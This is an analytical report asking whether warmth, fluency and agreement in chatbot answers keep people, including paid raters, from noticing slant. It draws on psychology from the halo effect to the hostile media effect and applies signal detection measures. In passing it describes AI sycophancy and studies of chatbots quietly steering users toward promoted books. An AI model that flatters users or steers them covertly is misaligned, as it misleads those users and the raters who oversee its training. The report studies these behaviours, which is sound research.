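# Do charm and fluency keep people from noticing bias in AI models?

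## What the question is and how noticing is measured

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them about health, shopping, politics and their private lives. Their answers are sometimes biased towards a party, a product, a group or an opinion. The companies that build the models, and many of the researchers who study them, count on readers to notice this bias. But the answers also tend to be well written and friendly, and many writers suspect that this makes the bias harder to notice.

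Suppose a town is about to vote on closing its high street to cars, and a resident asks a chatbot whether the plan is a good one. The answer spends three sentences on cleaner air, fewer accidents and busier cafés. It gives half a clause to shopkeepers who fear for their trade and doesn't mention residents who can't walk far. A dry version opens with "Pedestrianisation has the following effects" and lists the points. A charming version first praises the resident for thinking the matter through before the vote and agrees that the street has felt unsafe lately, then makes the same points in the same proportions. Neither version has to contain a false statement. The question is whether a resident who reads the charming version is less likely to notice how little it says about the plan's drawbacks.

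### Why raters' blind spots matter

Raters, the people whom companies pay or invite to compare model answers, influence what a model writes for everybody. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic procedure in three steps. A company first trains the model to answer questions, since a raw model only continues the text it receives. Raters then compare answers and pick the better ones, and the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their picks. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If raters overlook a slant whenever the answer is pleasant, nothing in these steps will correct them, because the reward model learns only from their picks. Lambert says that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts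 warrant, appears in such data because of "issues within humans", and that labelling instructions often fail to cover it. AI systems now do part of the grading, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### What "charming" covers

The two answers about the high street differ in more than one way, so the differences need separate names. Fluency is how easily a text reads, which depends on its grammar, order, clarity and confident wording. Warmth is a friendly, caring or personal tone, whatever the content. Lambert illustrates it with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. The blunt reply is to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The warm one acknowledges the stress first, then offers much the same advice. Agreement is content that takes the user's side or confirms the user's view. Where a study mixes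 warmth and agreement, this report uses "charm" for the combination.

Researchers cannot assume that a more flattering answer will also seem warmer. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged answers about personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical, through affirmative, to "hyper-sycophantic". They perceived more sycophancy at the higher levels, with an especially sharp rise between affirmative and sycophantic answers. In most conditions, they perceived less warmth once the answers became sycophantic.

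Agreement raises a further difficulty because it is part of the content. A response can be made more fluent or warmer while the case for and against stays the same, but adding agreement often changes that case. For example, telling the resident that the street does feel unsafe adds a little weight to one side.

### Noticing, being influenced and liking

Noticing a slant, being influenced by it and liking the answer are separate outcomes, so a study of one does not measure the others. For example, a reader can notice a slant and still vote for the scheme it favors, or miss the slant but dislike the answer and ignore it.

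*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured influence and noticing separately. Participants chose an e-book using a search page or a chatbot, without knowing that the researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the titles to promote. The researchers measured influence by which book each participant chose. A survey afterwards asked participants how satisfied they were, whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which products the system had favoured. Asking which products were favoured is a useful check, because participants could say they had perceived bias without having noticed any. Most participants had noticed nothing.

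Survey wording affects how well a study measures whether people notice bias. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) compared several statements that people could accept or reject about an AI answer, including "I approve of this AI response", "This AI response is fair" and "This AI response is biased against my view". The statement about bias tracked approval least closely, partly because it was the only item on which agreeing meant a negative rating, and people make mistakes on such items. The statement also leaves a gap for research on charm, because it doesn't cover answers that lean towards the reader's view. A reader could notice such a slant and still truthfully reject the statement.

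Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it. They point out that people sometimes rely on systems they say they do not trust. Neither trust nor reliance is the same as failing to notice bias. For example, someone may accept an answer unchecked because checking is a nuisance.

### Slant and factual error

A slant is a systematic lean in what an answer includes, stresses or omits. Companies describe the problem in similar terms. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets out the company's working definition of political bias, and MediaPost, a trade publication, lists the forms that OpenAI found most often. One was "asymmetric coverage", where a response emphasises one side of a question that warrants several perspectives, as the high-street answer does.

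Many studies of fluency and trust use factual errors as a stand-in for slant, because researchers and participants can look up whether a statement is false. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) says that checking data will catch a model's fabrications but not its bias. That is a little too strong, since a reader who consults a second source may discover what the first left out. But the reader would first have to suspect an omission, without any suspicious sentence in the text to prompt them.

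People are fairly good at the easier task of telling true news from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rated true news as much more accurate than news fact-checkers had debunked, by about 1.1 standard deviations. They were slightly better at doubting the false items than at believing the true ones. These results are limited evidence about whether people notice slant, because the false items could be checked and the researchers had asked participants to judge them, while people reading on their own have no such prompt.

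### The usual claim

The usual claim is that surface polish lowers scrutiny. Jaidka and Cai write that users take politeness, coherence and responsiveness as signs of competence, and that these cues "reduce critical scrutiny". For that statement they cite a 2004 article by Sundar on the effects of interactivity, published eighteen years before ChatGPT. The chatbot experiments they cite nearby mostly concern whether readers overestimate how correct or credible an answer is. They are more guarded elsewhere in their review, where they call it an open empirical question whether people who accept a chatbot's answers really regard it as a trustworthy authority.

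Awad, El-Naggar and colleagues (2026), in *Managing generative-AI health information resilience*, propose a similar mechanism called "authority substitution", in which people take the quality of communication as evidence of competence. They seem right to caution that the size of the effect still needs direct testing, and that older research on automation offers a conceptual link to language models rather than direct evidence about them.

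*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes a "Fluency Trap", in which readers keep trusting fluent text as though it still took effort to produce. It reports that participants who had no signal of where the text came from gave fluent fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These readers missed the errors, but showing that fluency was the reason would require testing the same errors in clumsy prose. Showing that fluency also hides slant would take further evidence.

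### Sensitivity and threshold

Measuring whether people notice bias requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of people who call a slanted answer slanted, and the false alarm rate is the share who call a balanced answer slanted. If both rates are 54%, the readers are doing no better than guessing.

Psychologists combine the two with signal detection theory. The theory treats a reader as someone who forms some amount of suspicion about each answer and reports a slant when the suspicion passes a cut-off. Slanted answers arouse more suspicion on average than balanced ones, but the two distributions overlap, so mistakes are unavoidable. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in units of their spread. The threshold, written c, is where the reader puts the cut-off relative to their midpoint. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the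 standard formulas, which in the present terms are:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. A d′ of zero means readers cannot tell slanted answers from balanced ones. A higher c means they need more suspicion before they report a slant.

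Here is an invented example, with two different things that charm might do.

| Presentation | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54% | 30% | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Charming, threshold moves | 35% | 15% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Charming, sensitivity falls | 35% | 30% | 0.14 | 0.45 |

For the plain answers, z(54%) is 0.10 and z(30%) is −0.52, so d′ is about 0.62. In the second row, charm cuts the share of readers who report the slant from 54% to 35%, but it also halves the false alarm rate, from 30% to 15%. Since z(35%) is −0.39 and z(15%) is −1.04, d′ is about 0.65. These readers tell slanted from balanced answers about as well as before, but they are less willing to report a slant. Someone who looked only at the share reporting the slant would wrongly conclude that charm keeps people from noticing it.

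Subtracting one percentage from the other would have led to a different conclusion, since the gap shrinks from 24 points to 20. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) warn in *Re-examining the bad news game* that simple difference scores still mix up people's ability to discriminate with their general readiness to say yes. The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion varies equally for slanted and balanced answers. Seabrooke and colleagues avoid this assumption by collecting ratings on a seven-point scale and calculating both rates at every possible cut-off.

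In the third row the detection rate is again 35%, but false alarms have stayed at 30% and d′ has dropped to 0.14, which means that here charm did make the slant harder to see.

The two cases call for different remedies. Readers whose threshold has risen have the evidence but hold back from calling it bias, so a warning or a direct request to look for slant may be enough. Readers who have lost sensitivity need help seeing the slant, perhaps from a second answer they can compare with the first. Telling them to be more suspicious would mostly lead them to accuse balanced answers of bias more often. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, make the converse point about false news, that training people to discriminate better would probably do little for those whose problem is their threshold. (They measure readiness to accept a statement as true, so their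 low threshold corresponds to a high one here.) They also describe a "myside bias", in which people need weaker grounds to accept claims that fit their own views. If agreement from a chatbot works in the same way, it should mainly shift the threshold.

Confusing general scepticism with the ability to tell true from false has already misled people about one intervention. Bad News is a free browser game in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it themselves. Early evaluations found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards, which looked like success. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed the available data and found that, in all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of news in general without getting better at telling true from false. Seabrooke and colleagues followed up one of the two exceptions with 150 Indian participants, varying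 which headlines came before the game and which came after, and found no significant change in discrimination. General scepticism does harm when most of the news people meet is true. Similarly, a rater who learned to suspect every AI answer would mark down balanced answers as well as biased ones.

Researchers can use d′ to measure how well people detect slant as well as falsehood. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), readers marked biased words in news statements, and researchers scored their markings with both d′ and F1, an accuracy score that ignores neutral words correctly left unmarked. A gauge showing how much bias a text contained improved F1 but had no significant effect on d′.

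The method requires knowing which answers are slanted. Stanford's business school describes a survey in which Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. These ratings are good evidence of *perceived* slant, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate or a false alarm rate unless someone has first established, independently of the ratings, which answers were slanted.

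### The ideal experiment

An experiment with four groups would settle the question. Researchers write a slanted and a balanced answer to the same question, produce each in a plain and a pleasing version, and randomly assign each reader to one of the four. Independent judges, who see only a list of the points each answer makes, confirm that the plain and pleasing versions lean equally. Each reader then says whether the answer was slanted and, if so, in which direction. Researchers calculate d′ and c for the two plain groups together and for the two pleasing groups together, then compare the results to see whether style changed either measure.

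A study should vary only one pleasing quality at a time. An editor can change an answer's fluency or warmth without altering its points. To vary agreement, researchers would have to let the chatbot side with the reader on something unrelated to the slant, or have the slant favour the reader's own view in half the cases. Asking about bias puts the idea into people's heads, so the study should measure influence and liking first, then ask an open question about anything odd in the answer, and only then ask directly about bias.

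Existing studies supply parts of this design. Salvi and colleagues asked about noticing directly, but all their conditions contained promoted books, so they had no neutral session from which to calculate a false alarm rate. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 804 people read an answer about a personal conflict. The answer either endorsed the user's behaviour or did not, and its style was either human-like or machine-like, which separates the effect of agreement from that of style. The main outcomes measured influence and liking rather than noticing: how far participants thought the user was in the right, how willing they would be to repair the relationship, and how they rated the answer and the model.

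The ideal experiment would also have to be large. With 200 readers in each of the four groups, one answer per reader and rates like those in the table, a charm effect that halved sensitivity would reach statistical significance only about 40% of the time. Raising that to the usual 80% would take roughly 550 readers per group.

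## Psychology before chatbots: the halo effect, ease of reading and liked speakers

Psychologists studied parts of this problem long before chatbots existed, in research on army officers, lecturers, shop assistants and television news. The claim that polish lowers scrutiny comes mostly from their work. Much of that work holds up, but the experiments usually measured whether people liked a speaker or believed a message, and only occasionally whether they noticed that the message was one-sided.

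### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency for a general impression, such as liking, to influence judgments of unrelated qualities. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), which looked at how army officers graded their men. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives some of Thorndike's figures. When one judge graded 137 aviation cadets, the marks for intelligence had a correlation of 0.64 with the marks for character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. (A correlation of 0 means two sets of marks are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.) The correlation with physique is suspiciously high, because intelligent people aren't usually that much better built than others. Eight judges also graded the same men on general ability as officers and on flying, a far more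 specialised skill, and those marks had an average correlation of 0.67.

Correlations like these can't prove that one impression changed another. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, point out that pleasant people might really be better looking on average. To test whether likeability changes other impressions, a researcher has to vary how likeable someone is while keeping the person's other traits the same.

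Nisbett and Wilson therefore filmed two interviews with the same man, a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. He was warm, enthusiastic and respectful of his students in one, but cold in the other, where he explained that he gave weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. Both interviews lasted about seven minutes and covered the same questions. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan watched one version, then said how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

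On an eight-point scale, average liking was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Mannerisms followed the same pattern. Students who saw the warm version split about evenly on his accent, while the great majority of the others disliked it. The man might of course have smiled more when he was being warm, so the researchers showed both films without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in the two. (A silent film can't show whether he thickened his accent when he was being cold, so the result for accent is a little less secure.)

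Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the students whether liking the instructor had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 the reverse question, whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said these traits had made them like him less, though the influence ran roughly the other way, from their dislike of him to their ratings of the traits. When the researchers pressed the students afterwards, most stuck to their denials, some heatedly.

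Each student had seen only one version and had nothing to compare it with, so their denials count less against them than they seem to. Chatbot users are in the same position. The experiment shows that liking changes judgments, but not that it makes people miss something they would otherwise have seen, because whether an accent is appealing is a matter of taste.

The instructor also welcomed class discussion in the warm version and mostly forbade it in the cold one, so students may have been reacting to his views on teaching as well as his manner. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, a later experiment, avoids this problem by changing only what students heard about a lecturer beforehand. Students who expected a warm person rated the lecturer as more effective, humorous and humane than did students who expected a cold one.

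One older experiment comes closer to the work of chatbot raters, who grade texts. As Nisbett and Wilson describe it, Landy and Sigall (1974) had male students grade an essay that they believed an attractive or an unattractive woman had written. The students gave the essay much higher marks when they thought the writer was attractive, and the gap was widest when the essay was poor. This is worrying for anyone who asks raters to score an answer separately for friendliness, accuracy and balance, because poor answers may benefit most from the halo effect.

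### The Doctor Fox lecture

*The Doctor Fox Lecture* (Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, 1973) is probably the most famous demonstration that charm can hide a lack of content. The researchers hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him lecture on game theory in medical education. The lecture was deliberate nonsense, full of contradictions, invented words and references to unrelated topics, but he delivered it with warmth and humour. Three audiences of psychiatrists, psychologists, social work educators and administrators rated it favourably. According to *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977), nobody realised the lecture was nonsense.

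The study supports much less than its fame suggests. It had no control group, so nobody knows how the same audiences would have rated a dull nonsense lecture or a charming sensible one. The questionnaire used yes-or-no questions, and people tend to answer yes to those whatever the subject. The speaker was also vouched for in the introduction. Most importantly, the researchers claimed that listeners wrongly felt they had learned something, but never tested the listeners or asked whether they had learned anything.

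Ware, one of the three original researchers, soon ran a much better version. In *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, Ware and Williams (1974) had the same actor record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. There were three versions of the lecture, with 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, and anecdotes and circular remarks filled the gaps. The actor recorded each version twice, once in an expressive, friendly way and once in a flat one. The researchers randomly assigned 207 students to the six recordings and gave no introduction. The students rated the lecture on 18 items and took a 26-question test.

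| Delivery | Points covered | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Expressive | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Expressive | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

With flat delivery, cutting the lecture from 26 content points to 4 lowered its rating by 14.3 points. With expressive delivery, the same cut lowered the rating by only 4.1 points, which could be chance. Dividing each drop by the spread of the ratings puts it in the same kind of unit as d′ and gives about 1.1 for the flat lectures and 0.3 for the expressive ones. So the ratings were much less sensitive to missing content when the speaker was charming. This is the closest result in the older literature to the third row of the previous section's invented table, where charm makes a slant harder to see. But each group had only about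 35 students, and the data would also fit a true drop of eight or nine rating points for the expressive lectures.

Students scored higher after the expressive lectures at every level of content, because they learned more or at least tried harder on the test. The expressive lecture with 4 points produced the same average score as the flat one with 26. It was therefore reasonable for students to prefer the expressive lectures. But among those lectures, test scores still fell as the content was reduced, while the ratings barely fell.

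In a 1976 follow-up, Williams and Ware also varied students' motivation by telling some before the lecture that they would be tested and others only afterwards. Knight reports that the ratings of expressive lectures again did not reflect how much the lectures covered.

Peer and Babad showed the original film to university students in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), removing the 1973 study's weaknesses one at a time. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lecture*, reports that they replaced yes/no answers with six-point scales, dropped the flattering introduction, reversed the wording of the questions and, in some groups, warned students about the habit of agreeing with survey statements. They also tried the film on graduate students who had studied game theory. The students still liked Doctor Fox. Peer and Babad then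 asked whether the students had learned anything, a question the 1973 study had left out, and almost all of them said no.

The students enjoyed the lecture and still knew it was empty. From their satisfaction scores alone, a researcher would have concluded that charm had fooled them, as people did for forty years. But it is easier to notice that a whole lecture is nonsense than that a sensible one leaves out the other side, and these students said the lecture was empty only after somebody asked.

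### Ease of reading

People know from experience that familiar things are easy to read, and they seem to take ease of reading as a sign of familiarity. Familiar claims also feel true, perhaps because a claim someone has met before is more likely to be widely believed. If both steps are right, a clear typeface should make a statement more believable.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this with statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". The 229 students judged 32 statements about famous and obscure cities, shown on a white screen in colours that were easy to read, such as dark blue and red, or harder to read, such as yellow and light blue. They called the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones true more often.

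The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) pooled 70 studies of repetition, which also makes statements easier to process, and found that repeating a statement raised its perceived truth by about 0.49 standard deviations. The colour of print is also very different from the quality of prose. Schwarz (2020) separates ease of seeing words from ease of working out what they mean, and a chatbot's fluency is mostly the second kind. An experiment on rhyme by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) is closer to the chatbot case. Its participants were more likely to accept "woes unite foes" than the same thought without the rhyme.

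Ease of reading does not always make a statement seem truer. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, stress that the effect depends on how easy something feels relative to a standard, such as what the reader has just read or expected to read. That would weaken the effect for chatbots, whose answers are nearly all fluent. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found that people can learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, although they unlearn the usual link between ease and truth less readily when the ease comes from repetition than from colour. The finding in the title of *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* suggests that ease may partly strengthen whichever judgement people are asked to make. People who have seen plenty of fluent but wrong AI text might therefore come to distrust fluency, at least when asked about it.

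*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) directly studied whether people notice errors, which is a separate matter from how readily they believe a statement. Participants were asked an old trick question, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The instructions warned participants that some questions might be faulty and told them to write "can't say" in that case.

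With an easy font, 15 of 17 students (88%) answered "two" and one wrote "can't say". With a hard one, a grey imitation of brush handwriting, 8 of 15 (53%) answered "two" and 6 wrote "can't say". In a second experiment, 60 students answered a question about what swallowed Joshua in the Bible, though the right name is Jonah. The hard font cut the share who answered "whale" or "fish" from 47% to 23%. More students wrote "can't say" with the hard font (40%) than with the easy one (23%), but that difference could be due to chance.

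Song and Schwarz also included a sound question, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, the share who correctly answered Switzerland fell from 88% with the easy font to 53% with the hard one. This drop resembles the general wariness that the Bad News game produced, but nobody in either experiment answered "can't say" to this question, so the false alarm rate for faulty questions was zero in both fonts, while detection was higher with the hard one. These results suggest that hard print improved sensitivity and also made people less sure of what they knew, but that conclusion is tentative because each experiment had few students and only one trick question.

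A class project at the University of California, San Diego, repeated the Moses experiment online with 52 people. Boskovic (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, reports that 92% answered "two" with the easy font and 69% with the hard one. Only one person in the easy group showed any sign of noticing the mistake, compared with seven in the hard group. This time the font made no significant difference to the question about Switzerland. Boskovic suspects the brush font was odd enough that participants may have guessed its purpose and slowed down.

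The usual explanation is that a feeling of difficulty prompts people to switch from intuition to careful reasoning. If so, hard-to-read print should help with any problem that has a tempting wrong answer. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) reported this effect in *Overcoming Intuition*, using three short puzzles called the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. "Ten cents" comes to mind at once, but the correct answer is five cents. Among 40 participants, those who read the puzzles in a hard-to-read font solved more of them.

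Later research didn't support this result. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. The more than 7,000 participants solved an average of 1.43 puzzles out of three with easy fonts and 1.42 with hard ones. Hard fonts made people slightly slower but didn't make them noticeably more analytic. Meyer and colleagues found no benefit for people of higher or lower ability, on paper or on screen, in the laboratory or elsewhere. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit with a wider set of problems, whatever their participants' skill with numbers.

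Evidence on whether hard-to-read fonts reduce the framing effect is more mixed. The framing effect is the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses, such as lives saved or lives lost. Korn, Ries and colleagues found no reliable effect of these fonts on framing in a laboratory study of 158 people or an online study of 271, but a preregistered online study of 732 found some reduction in framing.

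None of this refutes the Moses result, since noticing a wrong name is a different task from solving a puzzle, but it does remove most of the support for the explanation. In a handful of small experiments, easy print made people worse at noticing an error, but a large body of evidence suggests that hard print doesn't generally make people think harder. Making chatbot text less pleasant to read would probably do little to protect users.

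### Two routes to persuasion

Psychologists' theories of persuasion from the 1980s try to explain when a speaker's charm matters. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), Petty and Cacioppo start from the fact that nobody can think hard about every message. Whether people think hard about a particular message depends on whether they are willing and able to. They are more willing if the topic matters to them personally, and more able if they are well informed, rested and free of distractions. People who are both willing and able take the "central route", working through the arguments and responding to each. If their responses are mostly favourable, their attitude moves towards the message, and the change tends to last. People who are unwilling or unable take the "peripheral route", relying on a cue that needs little thought, such as how expert or likeable the speaker is.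 This can also change their attitude, but the change tends to fade sooner.

Shelly Chaiken's theory is similar. It distinguishes "systematic" processing, which is careful thought, from "heuristic" processing, which relies on simple rules such as "people I like are usually right". In her account, people think only until they feel confident enough for their purpose, and they can use both kinds of processing at once.

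Chaiken's 1980 paper, *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion*, tested the theory with likeable and unlikeable speakers. Students read a message that gave either two or six arguments for its position. The speaker had earlier made himself likeable by praising undergraduates, or unlikeable by insulting them. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it, and others expected to discuss a different one. Students who expected the same topic changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two, and the speaker's likeability made no significant difference. The other students changed their opinions more when the speaker was likeable, and paid little attention to the number of arguments.

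In a second experiment, Chaiken had some students read five arguments from an unlikeable speaker and others read one argument from a likeable speaker. Students for whom the topic mattered were persuaded more by the five arguments. The other students were, if anything, persuaded more by the likeable speaker's single argument.

Later work showed that liked or trusted sources can also sway people who are thinking carefully, if the message is ambiguous. In *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing* (1994), Chaiken and Maheswaran gave people a description of a new telephone answering machine, supposedly from either a respected consumer magazine or a discount store's sales material. When the decision mattered, people judged the machine on the description if it was clearly good or clearly bad. If the description was mixed, they still thought about it carefully, but they rated the machine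 more favourably when the source was the magazine, because the source had affected how they interpreted the details. An answer about a contested political question is more like the mixed description than the clear ones.

The other problem, omission, is more serious. The involved students in Chaiken's experiment thought hard about the arguments they were given, and were more persuaded by the speaker who gave more arguments for one side. Nothing in the experiment required them to ask which arguments were missing. The high-street answer would do well with such readers, and a resident who thinks hard about its points may end up more convinced than one who skims them. Careful thought protects people from bad arguments, but it helps them notice a missing one only if they already know enough to supply it.

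### Flattery and suspicion

In Chaiken's experiment, praising the audience made the speaker likeable. In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), Vonk found that people who were flattered liked the flatterer more than onlookers did, which Vonk puts down largely to people's wish to think well of themselves. An earlier paper by Vonk, *The Slime Effect* (1998), found that observers who read about someone being pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates formed a very bad opinion of that person and became suspicious of the pleasant behaviour itself.

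In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), Fogg and Nass tested whether flattery works when it comes from a computer. Their 41 participants played a guessing game with a computer that gave them feedback. One group received praise and believed it reflected how well they were doing. A second group received the same sort of praise but had been told it had nothing to do with their performance, and a third received neutral feedback. Participants who knew the praise was meaningless still felt better, thought they had done better and had a higher opinion of the computer than those who received neutral feedback. They responded much like the participants who thought the praise was sincere.

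Knowing that praise is empty doesn't cancel its effect. Chan and Sengupta (2010) found a subtler version of this in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, in which shoppers received a leaflet complimenting their sense of style. People discounted the compliment when they had time to say what they thought of the store, but measures of their quick, automatic reactions still showed a more favourable attitude. These findings concern flattery, though, and a person can see through a compliment without noticing that the advice that follows it is one-sided.

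In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) describe when people do become suspicious. They argue that people learn over a lifetime how others try to persuade them. Once someone recognises an action as a tactic, its meaning changes. For example, they hear "that jacket suits you" as a sales technique instead of a compliment. They may then discount the remark, distrust the speaker or stop listening.

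Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, found that this recognition depends on how easily a selfish motive comes to mind and whether the person has attention to spare. In one scenario, a shop assistant compliments a customer who is trying on a jacket, either before or after the sale. A compliment before the sale makes the motive fairly obvious, and people judged the assistant less sincere. But people playing the customer, who had the purchase to think about, were less likely to use what they knew about sales tactics than people who were only watching, unless something had made the motive especially obvious.

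A chatbot user is usually in the customer's position, busy with a problem and receiving any praise themselves. A chatbot's motive is also harder to see than a shop assistant's, since most chatbots have nothing obvious to sell in the conversation. That would help explain why most of the people whom Salvi and colleagues' chatbot steered towards promoted books noticed nothing. A rater who reads someone else's conversation is closer to Vonk's onlooker and should find flattery easier to spot, but a rater who grades answers to their own questions doesn't have that advantage.

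### Opposed sides and the same news

Agreement raises a different problem, because readers judge balance partly from their own position. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed Stanford students American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. Supporters of Israel, supporters of the Arab side and students with no strong view all watched the same broadcasts.

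Each side thought the news favoured the other. Pro-Arab students said on average that 42% of the references to Israel had been favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. Each side also expected the broadcasts to turn neutral viewers against it, and students with no strong view gave answers in between. Better-informed partisans tended to see more bias against their side.

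Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of how the broadcasts leaned, so they couldn't say which students were right, but at least one side must have been wrong. The pattern suggests that people take their own view as roughly the fair one, which would make a balanced report seem to lean against them and a report that leans moderately their way seem balanced.

In *Congenial Public, Contrary Press*, Gunther, Christen and colleagues (2001) tested this by having supporters and opponents of laboratory research on primates read news articles written to favour one side or the other. Readers on both sides responded to the slant, but the people it favoured saw it as milder than the other side did.

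An invented example shows how this affects the measures from the previous section. Suppose a committed reader calls 60% of balanced answers slanted, because they seem to lean the wrong way. The same reader calls 85% of hostile answers slanted, but only 30% of answers that lean towards the reader's own view. For hostile slant, d′ is 1.04 − 0.25, or about 0.8, so the reader detects it fairly well. For friendly slant, d′ is −0.52 − 0.25, or about −0.8. The negative value means that the reader does worse than guessing, calling balanced answers slanted more often than friendly ones. Researchers who combined both kinds of slant would get a detection rate of 57.5% and a d′ close to zero, and would wrongly conclude that this reader can't perceive slant at all. If the slant in a study favours each reader's view in half the cases, researchers therefore need to analyse the two halves separately.

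Friendly slant may be even harder to notice when it comes from a chatbot. In *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect* (2004), Gunther and Schmitt gave people with strong views on genetically modified food the same text as either a newspaper article or a student's essay. Readers thought the article leaned against them but found the essay neutral or slightly on their side. One likely reason is that a newspaper, unlike a student's essay, can sway the public, which puts partisans on their guard. A chatbot's private reply seems more like the essay because it reaches only one person, and a sycophantic model will also have adjusted it to that person's opinions.

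### Predictions for chatbots

These findings lead to different predictions for warmth, fluency and agreement. If warmth works through a halo, people should rate a warm answer as more balanced whether or not it is slanted. That would be a shift in their threshold for calling an answer biased, and asking directly about bias might undo much of it, as asking directly about learning did for Doctor Fox. Ware and Williams's results suggest a worse effect, a loss of sensitivity, where people rate charming answers similarly whether or not they have gaps. Fluency should have a small effect at most, and perhaps none once readers expect every answer to be fluent. Agreement looks the most dangerous of the three, because it can make a slanted answer seem fairer than a balanced one, and because people told to be more suspicious would suspect the balanced answer first.

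Involvement should also affect whether people notice bias, but it is unclear whether it helps or hurts. A paid rater on the hundredth answer of the day has less at stake than a resident about to vote, so the rater should rely more on tone and polish. The resident has a stronger reason to read closely but is also more likely to favor one side.

The older experiments can't settle these questions, mainly because few of them measured whether people noticed slant. Nisbett and Wilson measured taste, Reber and Schwarz measured belief, Chaiken measured changes of opinion, and Fogg and Nass measured mood and liking. Gunther and colleagues controlled the slant of articles and asked about it, but they didn't vary how pleasant the articles were. Experiments that separately vary a chatbot's tone and its agreement with users can test the predictions more directly.

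Song and Schwarz came closest to measuring a failure to notice, but their students already knew that the ark was Noah's, so they only had to check the question against memory to catch the error. Spotting slant can require facts the reader doesn't have, and that difference probably matters more than the font. The resident who asks about the high street may never have heard that some neighbours can't walk far. If so, reading the answer more carefully won't reveal that it left those neighbours out, whatever its font or tone.

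## Studies of people who check automated advice

Readers may miss a slant because they lack the facts to see it. Aviation safety researchers studied an easier case, in which people had all the facts on a screen and a computer's advice beside them. Many followed the advice even when it was wrong. This tendency, called automation bias, produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

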